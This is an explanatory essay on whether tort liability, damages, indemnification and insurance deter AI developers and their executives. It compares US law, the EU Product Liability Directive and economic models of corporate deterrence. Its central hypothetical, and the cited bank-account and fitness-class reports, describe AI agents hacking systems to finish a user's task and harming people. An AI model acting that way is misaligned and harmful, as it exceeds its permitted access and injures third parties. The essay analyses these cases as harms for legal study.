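# Does liability deter AI developers when the company pays and not the people who decided?

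## Who decides, who is sued and who pays

Tort liability is the duty under civil law to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, apart from any contract. The prospect of paying damages also gives people a reason to take care, an effect called deterrence. AI companies are subject to tort law like any other business. In the United States, where regulation of AI development is still thin, Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects judge-made tort law to be the main form of AI governance until legislatures act. But a company acts through people, and the people who decide to release an AI system almost never pay the damages when it hurts someone. Scholars disagree about whether the threat of damages still changes what those people do.

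### From a release decision to a payment

Suppose a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, is ready to sell an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself on websites and other people's computers. Its safety team reports that in some tests the agent broke into systems because that was the quickest way to finish the task. The team asks for six more weeks before release. With a rival's launch two weeks away, the chief executive and the head of product release the agent on schedule. Some months later, a user tells the agent to get his mother an earlier hospital appointment. The agent breaks into the hospital's booking system and postpones other patients' appointments. One of those patients has a stroke that his original appointment would have prevented.

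The case is invented, but something similar has reportedly happened. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses an agent that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Axios reported a milder case from Australia, where a user asked his agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

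The stroke patient sues the developer. He may also sue the user, the hospital, or a business that customised the agent, and a court can divide responsibility among them. The developer notifies its liability insurer, which commonly pays for the defence. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so this one will probably settle too. The insurer pays the settlement above the deductible and up to the policy limit, and the company pays the rest. Next year's premium may rise, and the shareholders' stake is worth slightly less. The chief executive and the head of product have perhaps spent some days with lawyers, but neither has paid anything.

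### What the victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the usual elements: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. The patient must show that each element is more likely than not. On breach, the court asks what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. The patient's best evidence would be the safety team's report. Industry custom is also evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since a whole industry can be lax.

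Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. If a court put the release of agents that can hack in that class, the patient could win even against a developer that had taken the six weeks and every other sensible precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts rarely add activities to the class. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

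Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. The patient would argue that an agent prone to breaking into hospitals is defective, and his case would focus more on the agent's behaviour than on the meeting where it was approved. Although often described as strict, product liability in practice mixes strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence, and the mix varies from state to state.

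If the patient wins, compensatory damages cover his medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Courts can add punitive damages, to punish and deter, but reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. A chief executive's decision to release the agent despite having read the test results might qualify.

### Why the company pays

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If an engineer negligently disabled a safeguard, the patient can recover from the company without showing that anyone above the engineer did wrong. The company can also be liable directly for its own failure to test, supervise or monitor, and then the patient need not identify a careless individual. According to Choi, a developer might avoid vicarious liability by using independent contractors for much of the work and then disclaiming responsibility for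 their mistakes.

The patient could also sue the engineer, who remains legally liable for her own negligence, but he has little reason to because the company has more money. If he does, the company usually still pays through indemnification, in which an organisation covers damages or legal costs that fall on its employees, officers or directors. California's labour code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, even when they followed an unlawful instruction, unless they believed it was unlawful at the time. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, allows a company to indemnify officers and directors who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests.

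Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance also pays claims made against a company's leaders, including some that the company cannot or may not indemnify. These policies usually exclude bodily injury, so the stroke patient's money would come from a different policy. D&O cover matters more when shareholders sue, for instance in a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers.

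Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, the victims don't recover the difference.

An officer is usually liable to the victim only if she committed, directed or authorised the wrongful act. The head of product who approved the release after seeing the test results is therefore more exposed to liability than a director who never heard of them, but indemnification and insurance normally cover what she would owe. Choi prefers negligence to rules about defective technology because it directs scrutiny at the people who build AI systems, who can otherwise dissociate themselves from the harm. But he also expects that if the law keeps treating developers as ordinary employees, their employers will have strong reasons to insure against the claims and defend their staff. A court could then examine an engineer's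 conduct in detail and make her employer pay the damages.

### The law in the United States

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Whether product liability also applies depends on whether a model is a "product" or a service, and no state court has clearly resolved that question for software in general. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer in the sparse case law was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. Choi raised a further doubt about whether AI is a product, because teams of people continually manage and service a deployed model behind the scenes. The answer became less predictable in 2025, when a federal trial court in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over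 a chatbot. The parties had agreed to settle by January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling.

The classification matters because each body of law leaves some victims out. Negligence law imposes a broad duty to avoid physical injury and property damage, but only a narrow one to avoid purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, and concludes that under existing doctrine nobody would be liable in negligence. That conclusion is in tension with the bank-account case, where he and his co-authors had considered liability plausible two years earlier. Product liability might help the defrauded consumer, but it does little when the model that causes harm was never sold or distributed commercially, for example when the developer is using it internally or a thief has copied it.

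Foreseeability is also unsettled. A court may refuse damages if the harm was too remote for the developer to anticipate. Where a third party misused the model, states may well reach different answers, as they have for gun manufacturers after mass shootings. Developers are less likely to succeed by arguing that the model itself was an independent actor. Choi thinks that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for the general kind of harm that follows, and California has since passed a law barring defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

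### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It also covers software supplied as a cloud service and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

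A product is defective under the directive if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", and a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. The stroke patient would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, without proving that anybody was careless. Several rules would help him:

- Once he has made his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the safety team's tests. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
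- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer may try to rebut the presumption.
- Terms of service cannot exclude or limit what the developer owes him.

The developer can argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would fail here, because the safety team had discovered it.

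The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. It does not provide for punitive damages. Manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain can be liable under it, but an employee does not become liable by approving a release. A victim can still bring a fault-based claim under national law, but a court applying only the directive can award full compensation without asking who approved the release.

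The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by one day. The 1985 directive continues to govern anything marketed earlier, so the regime a victim must use can depend on when a model was released in Europe. Member states also had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many started late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey made less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October and added a power to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).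 Ireland, where several AI developers have their European subsidiaries, had published no draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

The delay matters to victims because one private party can't sue another under a directive until national law creates the claim. The national laws will also differ in some details. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft omits it. Britain may follow the EU. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

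### Three questions and four views

Arguments about whether liability deters AI companies often conflate three questions: whether the company bears the cost, whether any individual bears it, and whether conduct changes. The answers can differ. A developer may pay a large settlement while the executives who approved the release keep their bonuses or have already moved to a competitor. A developer may also rewrite its release procedure without paying any damages, because it wants to avoid years of litigation. Liability can also change conduct for the worse. Ramakrishnan warns that it gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models. In the hospital case, the most damaging document is the safety team's report, and a company that had never run the tests would have no such report to hand over.

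Some people think making the company pay is enough to deter AI developers, because a firm that pays for its accidents will make its staff take care. Sceptics answer that the company treats the payment as a business expense, while the people who made the decision carry on as before. Others think the lawsuit deters more than the award does, by exposing internal documents, putting executives under oath and taking up their time. A fourth view is that decision-makers should pay part of the damages themselves, since only a personal loss will reliably influence the person who approves the release.

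## The view that making the company pay is enough

According to the economic theory of liability, the people who approve a release can have good reason to be careful even if they pay nothing themselves. A company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent that harm. Because it hires, pays, promotes and dismisses the people who take the precautions, it can give them a personal stake in avoiding accidents.

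### The company's calculation

The usual model has three quantities. The company spends an amount x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as the company spends more, although each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If the accident happens, it does harm worth H dollars. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that level, one more dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x) × H = 1, where p′(x) is the change in the probability for each extra dollar.

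A company that never pays damages bears only x so, customers and reputation aside, it does best by spending nothing. A company that pays H after every accident bears x + p(x) × H, the same sum society wants to minimise. Its cheapest choice is therefore also the socially best one, and no official has to work out which precautions it should take. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, proved a version of this result for a company that acts through employees. If damages equal the harm, the company will get its staff to take the best care it can induce.

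Suppose extra testing of an AI agent costs $20m and cuts the chance of a $1bn harm from 5% to 1%. This lowers the company's expected damages from $50m to $10m. The company does the testing because spending $20m saves it an expected $40m.

Now suppose that only 40% of such harms lead to a paid claim, because some victims never learn what hurt them and others can't prove it or can't afford to sue. Testing then saves the company only $16m in expected damages. The company therefore saves money by skipping the tests, even though they are worth as much to society as before.

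| Expected cost to the company | Without extra testing | With extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm leads to a paid claim | $50m | $10m + $20m = $30m |
| 40% of harms lead to a paid claim | $20m | $4m + $20m = $24m |
| 40% lead to a paid claim, damages multiplied by 2.5 | $50m | $10m + $20m = $30m |

The last row shows the standard remedy, in which courts divide the harm by the probability that the company will have to pay. Here that probability is 0.4, so damages are 2.5 times the harm. The company pays $2.5bn in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so each accident again costs it $1bn on average.

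The multiplier works only if the court knows roughly how many claims are missing. If every victim would have sued anyway, a multiplier of 2.5 would make the company willing to spend up to $100m on tests that prevent $40m of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell add that a company that pays more in damages than the harm it causes will charge too much for its product, and customers will buy too little of it. The legal limits on punitive damages would also apply, since the extra $1.5bn goes beyond compensation.

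Strict liability and negligence can both lead the company to test. Under a negligence rule, the company runs the tests to avoid liability if a court would consider it careless to skip them. It then pays nothing in the 1% of cases where the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability it pays in those cases too, so the product's price includes the remaining $10m of expected harm. Customers then buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the expected harm to strangers. For this reason Polinsky and Shavell prefer strict liability for companies, even where the law applies a negligence standard to employees.

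### Why the employer should be the one to pay

Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), compared vicarious liability with a rule under which only the employee is liable. He argued that the choice would hardly matter if employees could pay any judgment and bargaining cost nothing. Under either rule, the employer and employee would agree to divide the liability in whatever way suited them both, since the employer could promise to cover the employee or the employee could promise to reimburse the employer.

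Most employees can't pay a large judgment. An engineer with $2m in assets might do work that has a 1% chance of causing $1bn in harm. The expected harm is $10m, but her expected loss is at most $20,000. If she alone is liable, she and her employer together avoid nearly $10m in expected costs, which they can share through a higher salary and higher profits. They have little reason to insure her, since insurance would only make them pay for harm that strangers now bear. Sykes concluded that such an employee takes too little care, and that the business sells too much of a product whose price omits part of its cost. Vicarious liability makes the employer, which has the money to pay, liable as well.

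He also argued that companies usually bear risk better than their staff do. A judgment that would ruin an engineer costs each of a large company's shareholders very little, and most of them own shares in other companies. An engineer who had to carry the risk herself would demand higher pay. On this view, indemnification divides the risk reasonably. Polinsky and Shavell likewise think the law should let employees insure themselves or accept an indemnity, provided that the employee's liability and the company's add up to the harm.

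In principle, an employer that has paid damages can often recover them from the careless employee. Sykes noted, citing evidence from the 1940s and 1950s, that employers very rarely do so, since the lawsuit may cost more than the employee owns. The company therefore has to influence its staff by other means.

### How a company makes its staff careful

Whether making the company pay is enough depends largely on what the employer can see. Sykes explained that if the employer can easily check whether an employee took a precaution, it can order the precaution and dismiss anyone who disobeys. The penalty needn't be large, because the employee knows that disobedience will be discovered. If the employer sees only whether an accident happened, it has to tie pay to the result, so a careful employee may lose pay through bad luck and a careless one may go unpenalized. An AI developer can easily check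 whether a team ran the required tests, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the testers looked hard for failures they didn't want to find.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes how a company can prevent misconduct by its employees. It can screen applicants, require several managers or an outside lawyer to approve a risky decision, and dismiss wrongdoers. It can pay above the market rate so that employees lose more if they are dismissed. It can also base pay and promotion on profits over many years, which damages reduce, instead of on this year's profits, which a careless decision may increase. The paper cites empirical studies in which certain corporate crimes were more common where pay or performance reviews depended on short-run returns.

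In the hospital case, the chief executive was racing a rival. If her bonus depends on this quarter's sales, releasing early makes her richer. A board that expected to pay for every break-in could tie the bonus to five years' profits, let the head of safety delay a release, or pass over the head of product for promotion. The stroke patient wouldn't have to sue either executive, and no court would have to understand the company's pay scheme. Arlen and Kraakman regard this as a large advantage of strict liability because courts are poor judges of bonus plans, since a scheme that rewards good work may look much like one that rewards reckless work. The company knows its own business better than a court does, and it has reason to use that knowledge if it pays for the harm.

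*Beyond master-servant* (2005) criticises vicarious liability, but it also holds that organisations ultimately determine whether their people try to take worthwhile precautions.

### When penalties on employees add something

A company may want careful employees and still be unable to get them. Polinsky and Shavell show this with a hypothetical job in which an accident does $500,000 of harm. The probability of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if he takes care. Taking care costs him $2,000 in effort but prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile.

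The company is strictly liable but can't see whether the employee takes care. The worst it can do after an accident is withhold his wage. He will accept the job only if he expects to have $30,000 left after the cost of any care he takes. If he is careful, he keeps his wage 99% of the time, so the wage has to be $32,323. But carelessness adds only three percentage points to his risk of losing it, which costs him about $970 on average and saves him $2,000 of effort. He is therefore careless, even though the company would pay the full $500,000 for an accident.

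If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, on top of his lost wage, his wage has to rise to $33,333 to compensate him for the risk. Carelessness then costs him about $4,000 on average, twice what he saves by it, so he takes care. The company's expected cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the court subtracts the employee's fine from the company's damages. Polinsky and Shavell recommend that subtraction because the company has already paid for the fine through the higher wage.

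The fine helps only because the state can take more from the employee than his employer can. People who face prison for non-payment may borrow from relatives or sell what they own, while a company with a civil judgment has to find their assets first. If the employer could take just as much, the fine would add nothing, but the amount it could take would have to be close to the whole harm. In another of the paper's examples, the harm is $1m, the job is worth $50,000, and the employee needs $939,000 of assets that the company can collect.

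Few people could pay for $1bn of harm, so by this reasoning company liability alone will often produce too little care. Polinsky and Shavell expect this problem to be common, even among chief executives, and worse where an employee can hide his part in a team's mistake. Where even the largest fine is too small, they consider prison, preferably only for negligence, so that people who meet the required standard of care do not go to prison. They also warn that mistaken verdicts could make employees too cautious or keep them out of useful work.

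They consider raising the company's damages above the harm a poor substitute because the company is already doing what it can. But they accept that higher damages might persuade it to monitor staff more closely, or to pay them so well that they fear losing their jobs.

In their model, the employer can't observe how much care an employee takes, which fits the AI developer's engineers and testers better than its chief executive. The board could see her decision to release the agent and could have forbidden it. In her case, whether making the company pay is enough depends less on how much the company could take from her afterwards than on whether the board would have used its powers beforehand.

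### When liability discourages a company from looking

Arlen and Kraakman found a different problem, which is that strict liability may discourage companies from policing wrongdoing. Larger damages can make this problem worse. They distinguish policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make wrongdoing more likely to come to light, from preventive measures, which make it harder or less rewarding. Strict liability generally does give companies good reason to take preventive measures.

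In their example, five employees commit a wrong if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one wrong in five, so the company expects to pay one penalty. If it monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the authorities detect half of those, partly by using the company's records. The company then expects to pay one and a half penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but raises the expected penalties by half, so the company won't monitor, and doubling the penalty would double that increase.

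Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct by employees, but they think their basic conclusions also hold for accidents under strict liability. An AI developer could face the same choice when deciding whether to review what its agents do on customers' computers. Reviews would catch some break-ins early, but they would also create records for victims who might otherwise never have known whose agent had harmed them. Ramakrishnan makes the same point in warning that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models.

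Whether the problem arises depends on how much harm the measure prevents. In the $20m testing example, suppose the safety team's report is so damning that every victim with access to it wins, whereas only 40% would have been paid without it. Testing prevents four accidents in five, so it still lowers expected damages from $20m to $10m. But the company saves $10m instead of the $16m it would save if the report didn't help victims win, so it has even less reason to test.

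One remedy is to bar the use of a company's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, many American states had done this for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that such a privilege can also protect the guilty employees, and that the few companies caught by other means would have to pay enormous penalties to keep the average penalty for each wrong high enough. Another option is to lower the penalty as detection becomes likelier, so that each wrong costs the company the same on average and it isn't penalised for looking. But if employees can't see whether anyone is watching them, the company may announce a monitoring programme and save money by not running it.

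They prefer what they call a composite regime, in which a company faces a high penalty for each detected wrong, but a lower one if it monitored and investigated properly and reported what it found. Their formula sets each penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each wrong in their example does $10m of harm, the high penalty is $50m and the reduced one is $20m. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $50m in total for five wrongs. One that does expects to pay $30m for three, plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore monitors whenever that costs less than $20m, which is the harm done by the two wrongs it prevents.

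The reduced penalty stays above zero so that the company still has reason to prevent wrongs and to charge a price that covers them. The high penalty may have to exceed $50m, since a company that has already discovered a wrong compares the certain cost of reporting it with the risk of keeping quiet. If the authorities had a 30% chance of finding out on their own, the company would report the wrong and accept a $20m penalty only if the penalty for hiding it were more than about $67m. A high enough penalty for neglect also makes employees believe that the monitoring will happen.

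The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, follow this pattern in American criminal law, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines' incentives were inadequate. Ordinary tort damages don't follow it, because a stroke patient's medical bills are the same whether or not the developer reported the break-in. To follow it, a court would have to add something to compensation, such as punitive damages that it waives for companies with good monitoring. Harsher penalties alone may do little. Hamdani and Klement, writing about criminal liability after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm can discourage its members from monitoring one another.

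### Weil's case for AI liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has applied this theory to AI most fully. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had described tort law as a gap-filler until regulation arrives. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models puts strangers at risk, and that developers don't bear the cost of that risk. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and their textbook answer is to make whoever creates it pay.

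The usual instrument for pollution is a tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. Regulators would struggle to tax the risk a training decision adds because they can't easily estimate it, but when an AI system harms someone, the victim can often trace the harm to that system and the company behind it.

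Weil's strongest reason for preferring liability to detailed rules is that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. A regulator can require well-established precautions but not ones that nobody has invented. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for new precautions, and most of the people able to find them work at the AI companies. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview by Filan, Weil said he would want a company that isn't confident in a system to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools for understanding it.

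This argument requires strict liability. Weil says that under negligence, a developer can avoid paying by following established safety practice, so it gains little by going further. Courts would also have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation, because AI may bring benefits that developers aren't paid for. Weil replies that strict liability should stop only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If society wants more of the unpaid benefits, he thinks it is better to subsidise them directly than to let developers harm strangers without paying compensation. He accepts that the objection would be strong if the benefits lost to liability outweighed the harm it prevented, and if governments had no better way to reward developers for those benefits. His answer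 is most convincing where a developer can cheaply reduce the danger without making the product much less useful, as in the testing example.

For liability to deter them, developers also have to expect it before they decide. Judges settle the law one case at a time, perhaps years after a release, so Weil wants legislatures to state the rules in advance. He also wants them to require liability insurance, partly because an insurer may judge the danger more soberly than the developer does.

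Weil concedes that damages cannot address some harms. A developer might publish a model that helps foreign competitors catch up, a rival might then cut corners to stay ahead, and the rival's system might hurt somebody. No court would hold the first developer liable. Companies could also escape liability by moving abroad, and a private company may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. He therefore allows for some direct regulation alongside liability.

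Weil's proposal is hard to reconcile with Arlen and Kraakman's analysis. He favors strict liability partly because courts don't have to decide what a careful developer would have done, but their remedy for companies that avoid looking for problems requires courts to judge how well a company monitored. A developer under plain strict liability might pay for precautions that clearly prevent accidents but neglect monitoring that mostly reveals them. Weil's reforms would need to include some reward for developers that investigate and disclose, or victims might have trouble finding the evidence his system depends on.

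### What the argument assumes

The view that making the company pay is enough assumes that damages are accurate. In the testing example, the company tests only if it expects to pay for at least half of the harm it does. If 80% of victims are paid and the courts value their losses at 60% of the true figure, the company pays for 48% of the harm and doesn't test. Such undervaluation is plausible. Weil told Filan that American damages for a death generally leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, which he considers a mistake. The gaps described in the previous section, such as the narrow duty to avoid purely financial loss, further reduce what the company pays.

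Weil argues that juries can be quite inaccurate without ruining the incentive, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to test responds to the average award. This argument suits strict liability better than negligence. Arlen and Kraakman point out that under negligence, companies that can't tell what standard a court will apply may take the wrong amount of care even if courts are right on average.

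The argument also depends on the company being able to pay. A developer with $400m to lose treats a $1bn harm as a $400m one, so testing again saves it just $16m. Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to cover, so Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have ended in catastrophe.

Finally, the company has to act in its owners' interests. Arlen and Kraakman assume throughout that it maximises profit, either because shareholders control its policies or because managers serve them faithfully. They consider this reasonable for companies run by their few owners, which made up more than 95% of the firms convicted in federal courts between 1984 and 1988. They acknowledge that managers of companies with widely traded shares bear much of the burden of preventing and policing wrongdoing but don't directly bear the damages. They still expect such managers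 to care a good deal about profit. Where managers don't, Arlen and Kraakman think that better-designed company liability won't solve the problem, and that the law may need penalties or rewards aimed at individuals.

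## The view that the cost stops at the institution

Sceptics of corporate liability point out that managers don't pay the damages themselves. In their view, a court can make the company pay every victim in full without changing how anyone there behaves.

### Damages against governments

Legal scholars have often assumed that a government will violate fewer people's rights if it has to compensate them, much as a company that pays for accidents will prevent more of them. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, rejected the comparison because governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. When a city compensates a man its police injured, taxpayers pay. The mayor can't keep the money the city would save by avoiding such payments, and she mainly wants to win the next election. The payment will change her policing policy only if she loses votes over it, and an aggressive policy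 may win her more votes than the settlements lose.

Settlements can lose a mayor votes, since the city can't spend the same money on libraries or roads. But a $1m payment may lose the mayor many votes or almost none, depending on who notices. A court that sets damages equal to the harm therefore can't know whether it is deterring the mayor too much, too little or not at all.

Only part of this argument applies to companies. A company can't raise taxes to cover its losses, and large enough losses will bankrupt it. Its shareholders want profit, which damages reduce, and its chief executive usually owns shares. But she and her managers, like the mayor, mostly spend other people's money. A head of product who hopes for promotion may care about a successful launch much as the mayor cares about votes, and may give little weight to a possible settlement years later.

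### Penalties too small to deter or too large to use

Coffee's *No Soul to Damn* (1981) makes the best-known case against relying on corporate penalties alone. It is mainly about crime, but Coffee thought the same problems arise in civil cases whenever deterrence seems to require a severe penalty.

He called the first problem the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10m can gain $1m by breaking the law and has an 8% chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $12.5m would make the expected penalty larger than the gain, but the company can't pay more than $10m, so a bigger fine adds no deterrence. The largest AI developers are far from this limit for most accidents, though a small developer would already be in the trap. If only 8% of victims of a $1bn harm won a claim, damages would have to be $12.5bn by the same arithmetic. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at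 the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), although it had also committed itself to about $895bn of purchases and leases.

If the company can pay, other people bear the loss. Shareholders lose first, then bondholders and other creditors. A company in serious trouble may lay off workers, and one with few competitors may raise its prices. Hardly any of these people had a say in the wrongdoing. Coffee argued that judges and regulators see this and penalise companies less severely. In 1980, for example, America's Consumer Product Safety Commission could have fined Bassett Furniture $1m over an unsafe crib in which several infants had strangled. It accepted $175,000 from a company with annual sales of $281m, apparently because most commissioners feared that insisting on a larger fine would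 delay a campaign to warn parents and supply repair kits.

Tort law is less exposed to this problem. A jury that awards the stroke patient his medical bills is compensating him rather than choosing a punishment. Coffee's worry applies more to punitive damages and to the multipliers that would make up for missing claims. Large penalties can also lead innocent companies to settle. In one of Coffee's examples, a company with a 10% chance of losing a $30m case does better to settle for $2.5m than to fight. If careful companies pay too, managers learn less from a settlement about what they should have done differently.

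Forty years later, Coffee (2021) observed that cash fines now seem mainly to raise the share price. A rise doesn't prove that the fine did the company no harm, since investors may have sold when the investigation began, fearing something worse. But an executive who holds shares will hardly feel punished if the price rises on the day her company settles. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, still thought that corporate criminal liability could deter, but that it largely fails to do so today, partly because courts give generous credit for compliance programmes that have failed. This is a problem for Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime, which works only if courts can reserve the lower penalty for companies that monitored properly.

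### What the decision-maker stands to lose

Even a penalty large enough to deter the company may not deter the person who decides. In the testing example, $20m of extra tests save the company an expected $40m in damages, so testing leaves it $20m better off. Suppose the manager who decides owns 0.1% of the company, so her share of that gain is $20,000. If the tests delay the launch and cost her a $500,000 bonus, she is $480,000 better off without them. She would have to own 2.5% of the company to break even. A founder who owns 10% and has no launch bonus gains $2m by testing.

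Higher damages are a clumsy way to persuade the manager. A court would have to award more than $13bn for a $1bn harm before her 0.1% stake outweighed the bonus. Damages that high would make the company itself willing to spend up to $520m on tests that prevent $40m of expected harm.

Coffee described a similar conflict for a division manager who can secure a foreign arms sale by bribing an official. If he refuses, he has a 75% chance of losing his position. If he pays, he has at most a 25% chance of a criminal conviction, which he considers three times as bad. At 25% the two risks are equally bad for him, and below that he does better to pay the bribe. The manager in the testing example has even less to fear from the law, because a civil judgment against her employer doesn't give her a criminal record or require her to pay anything.

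Delay weakens her incentive further. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites the sociologist John Downer's argument that organisations struggle to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, because managers hold a post for only a few years and investors watch quarterly earnings. Trout gives no figures on managers' tenure, but the problem doesn't depend entirely on tenure being short. Without the extra tests, one launch in twenty leads to an accident. The other nineteen managers launch on time without an accident, and their superiors may well promote them. The unlucky one may have left by the time a victim works out what happened, sues and settles. If she also sold her shares before investors heard about the accident, she loses nothing. Investors might have marked the shares down at once if they had known about the skipped tests, but outsiders rarely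 know such things.

Responsibility is also easy to spread around. In Coffee's account, headquarters demands, say, 15% more profit from a division and leaves the means to its manager, so senior executives needn't hear how he did it. Engineers who are devoted to a project may suppress bad safety findings, and middle managers edit the data they send upwards. Coffee admitted that he had deliberately exaggerated this account. It also fits an AI release imperfectly, because he blamed most serious safety violations on lower and middle managers, whereas the chief executive in the hospital case had the test results and made the decision herself. But in many companies she would have seen only a summary that several people had softened, and afterwards each of them could have blamed someone else.

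Optimism is a different problem because owning more of the company doesn't fix it. Suppose the founder with 10% thinks the danger is one-fifth of what it really is, so she believes testing would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. She expects the tests to cost the company $20m and save it $8m, which makes her share of the net loss $1.2m. She would skip the tests even if she owned the whole company, because she would then expect to lose the full $12m.

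Trout argues that this kind of mistake is likely at AI companies because technology founders are famously optimistic and tolerant of risk, and venture capitalists reward fast growth. The developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. The research he relies on concerns entrepreneurs in general, though, and he works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favours a larger role for insurers. Coffee cited role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks in small groups than alone, perhaps because a group feels better able to overcome difficulties. Later research found that groups tend to move further in whichever direction their members already leaned, so a cautious board may become more cautious.

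### Founders who control the company

Founders can own much less than 10% of their company, so they, like the manager, may lack the incentive that a large stake seems to provide. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept about 237 million shares, and the other six co-founders kept similar numbers. At the offer price of $83, his were worth nearly $20bn, or about 1.8% of the company's value, which The Tech Portal put at $1.1tn. If testing gained the company $20m, his share would be about $360,000, less than the manager's launch bonus. He and his co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him about $70,000 of that gain. The chief financial officer's shares and options come to less than 0.1% of the company, so his stake is no bigger than the manager's.

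A founder who owns 1.8% of the company takes the same share of its profits and its damages, so a small stake isn't a problem in itself. His interests differ from the company's only if he has another reason to launch early, such as fame, beating a rival, or the belief that the world is safer if his company leads. To someone with $20bn, any of these may matter more than $360,000. He then resembles Levinson's officials, who don't measure success in money.

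Anthropic's founders will also control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a new entity called Founder LLC, though they will own only about an eighth of the company. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The other owners would bear about seven-eighths of any damages but could not outvote the founders on those matters.

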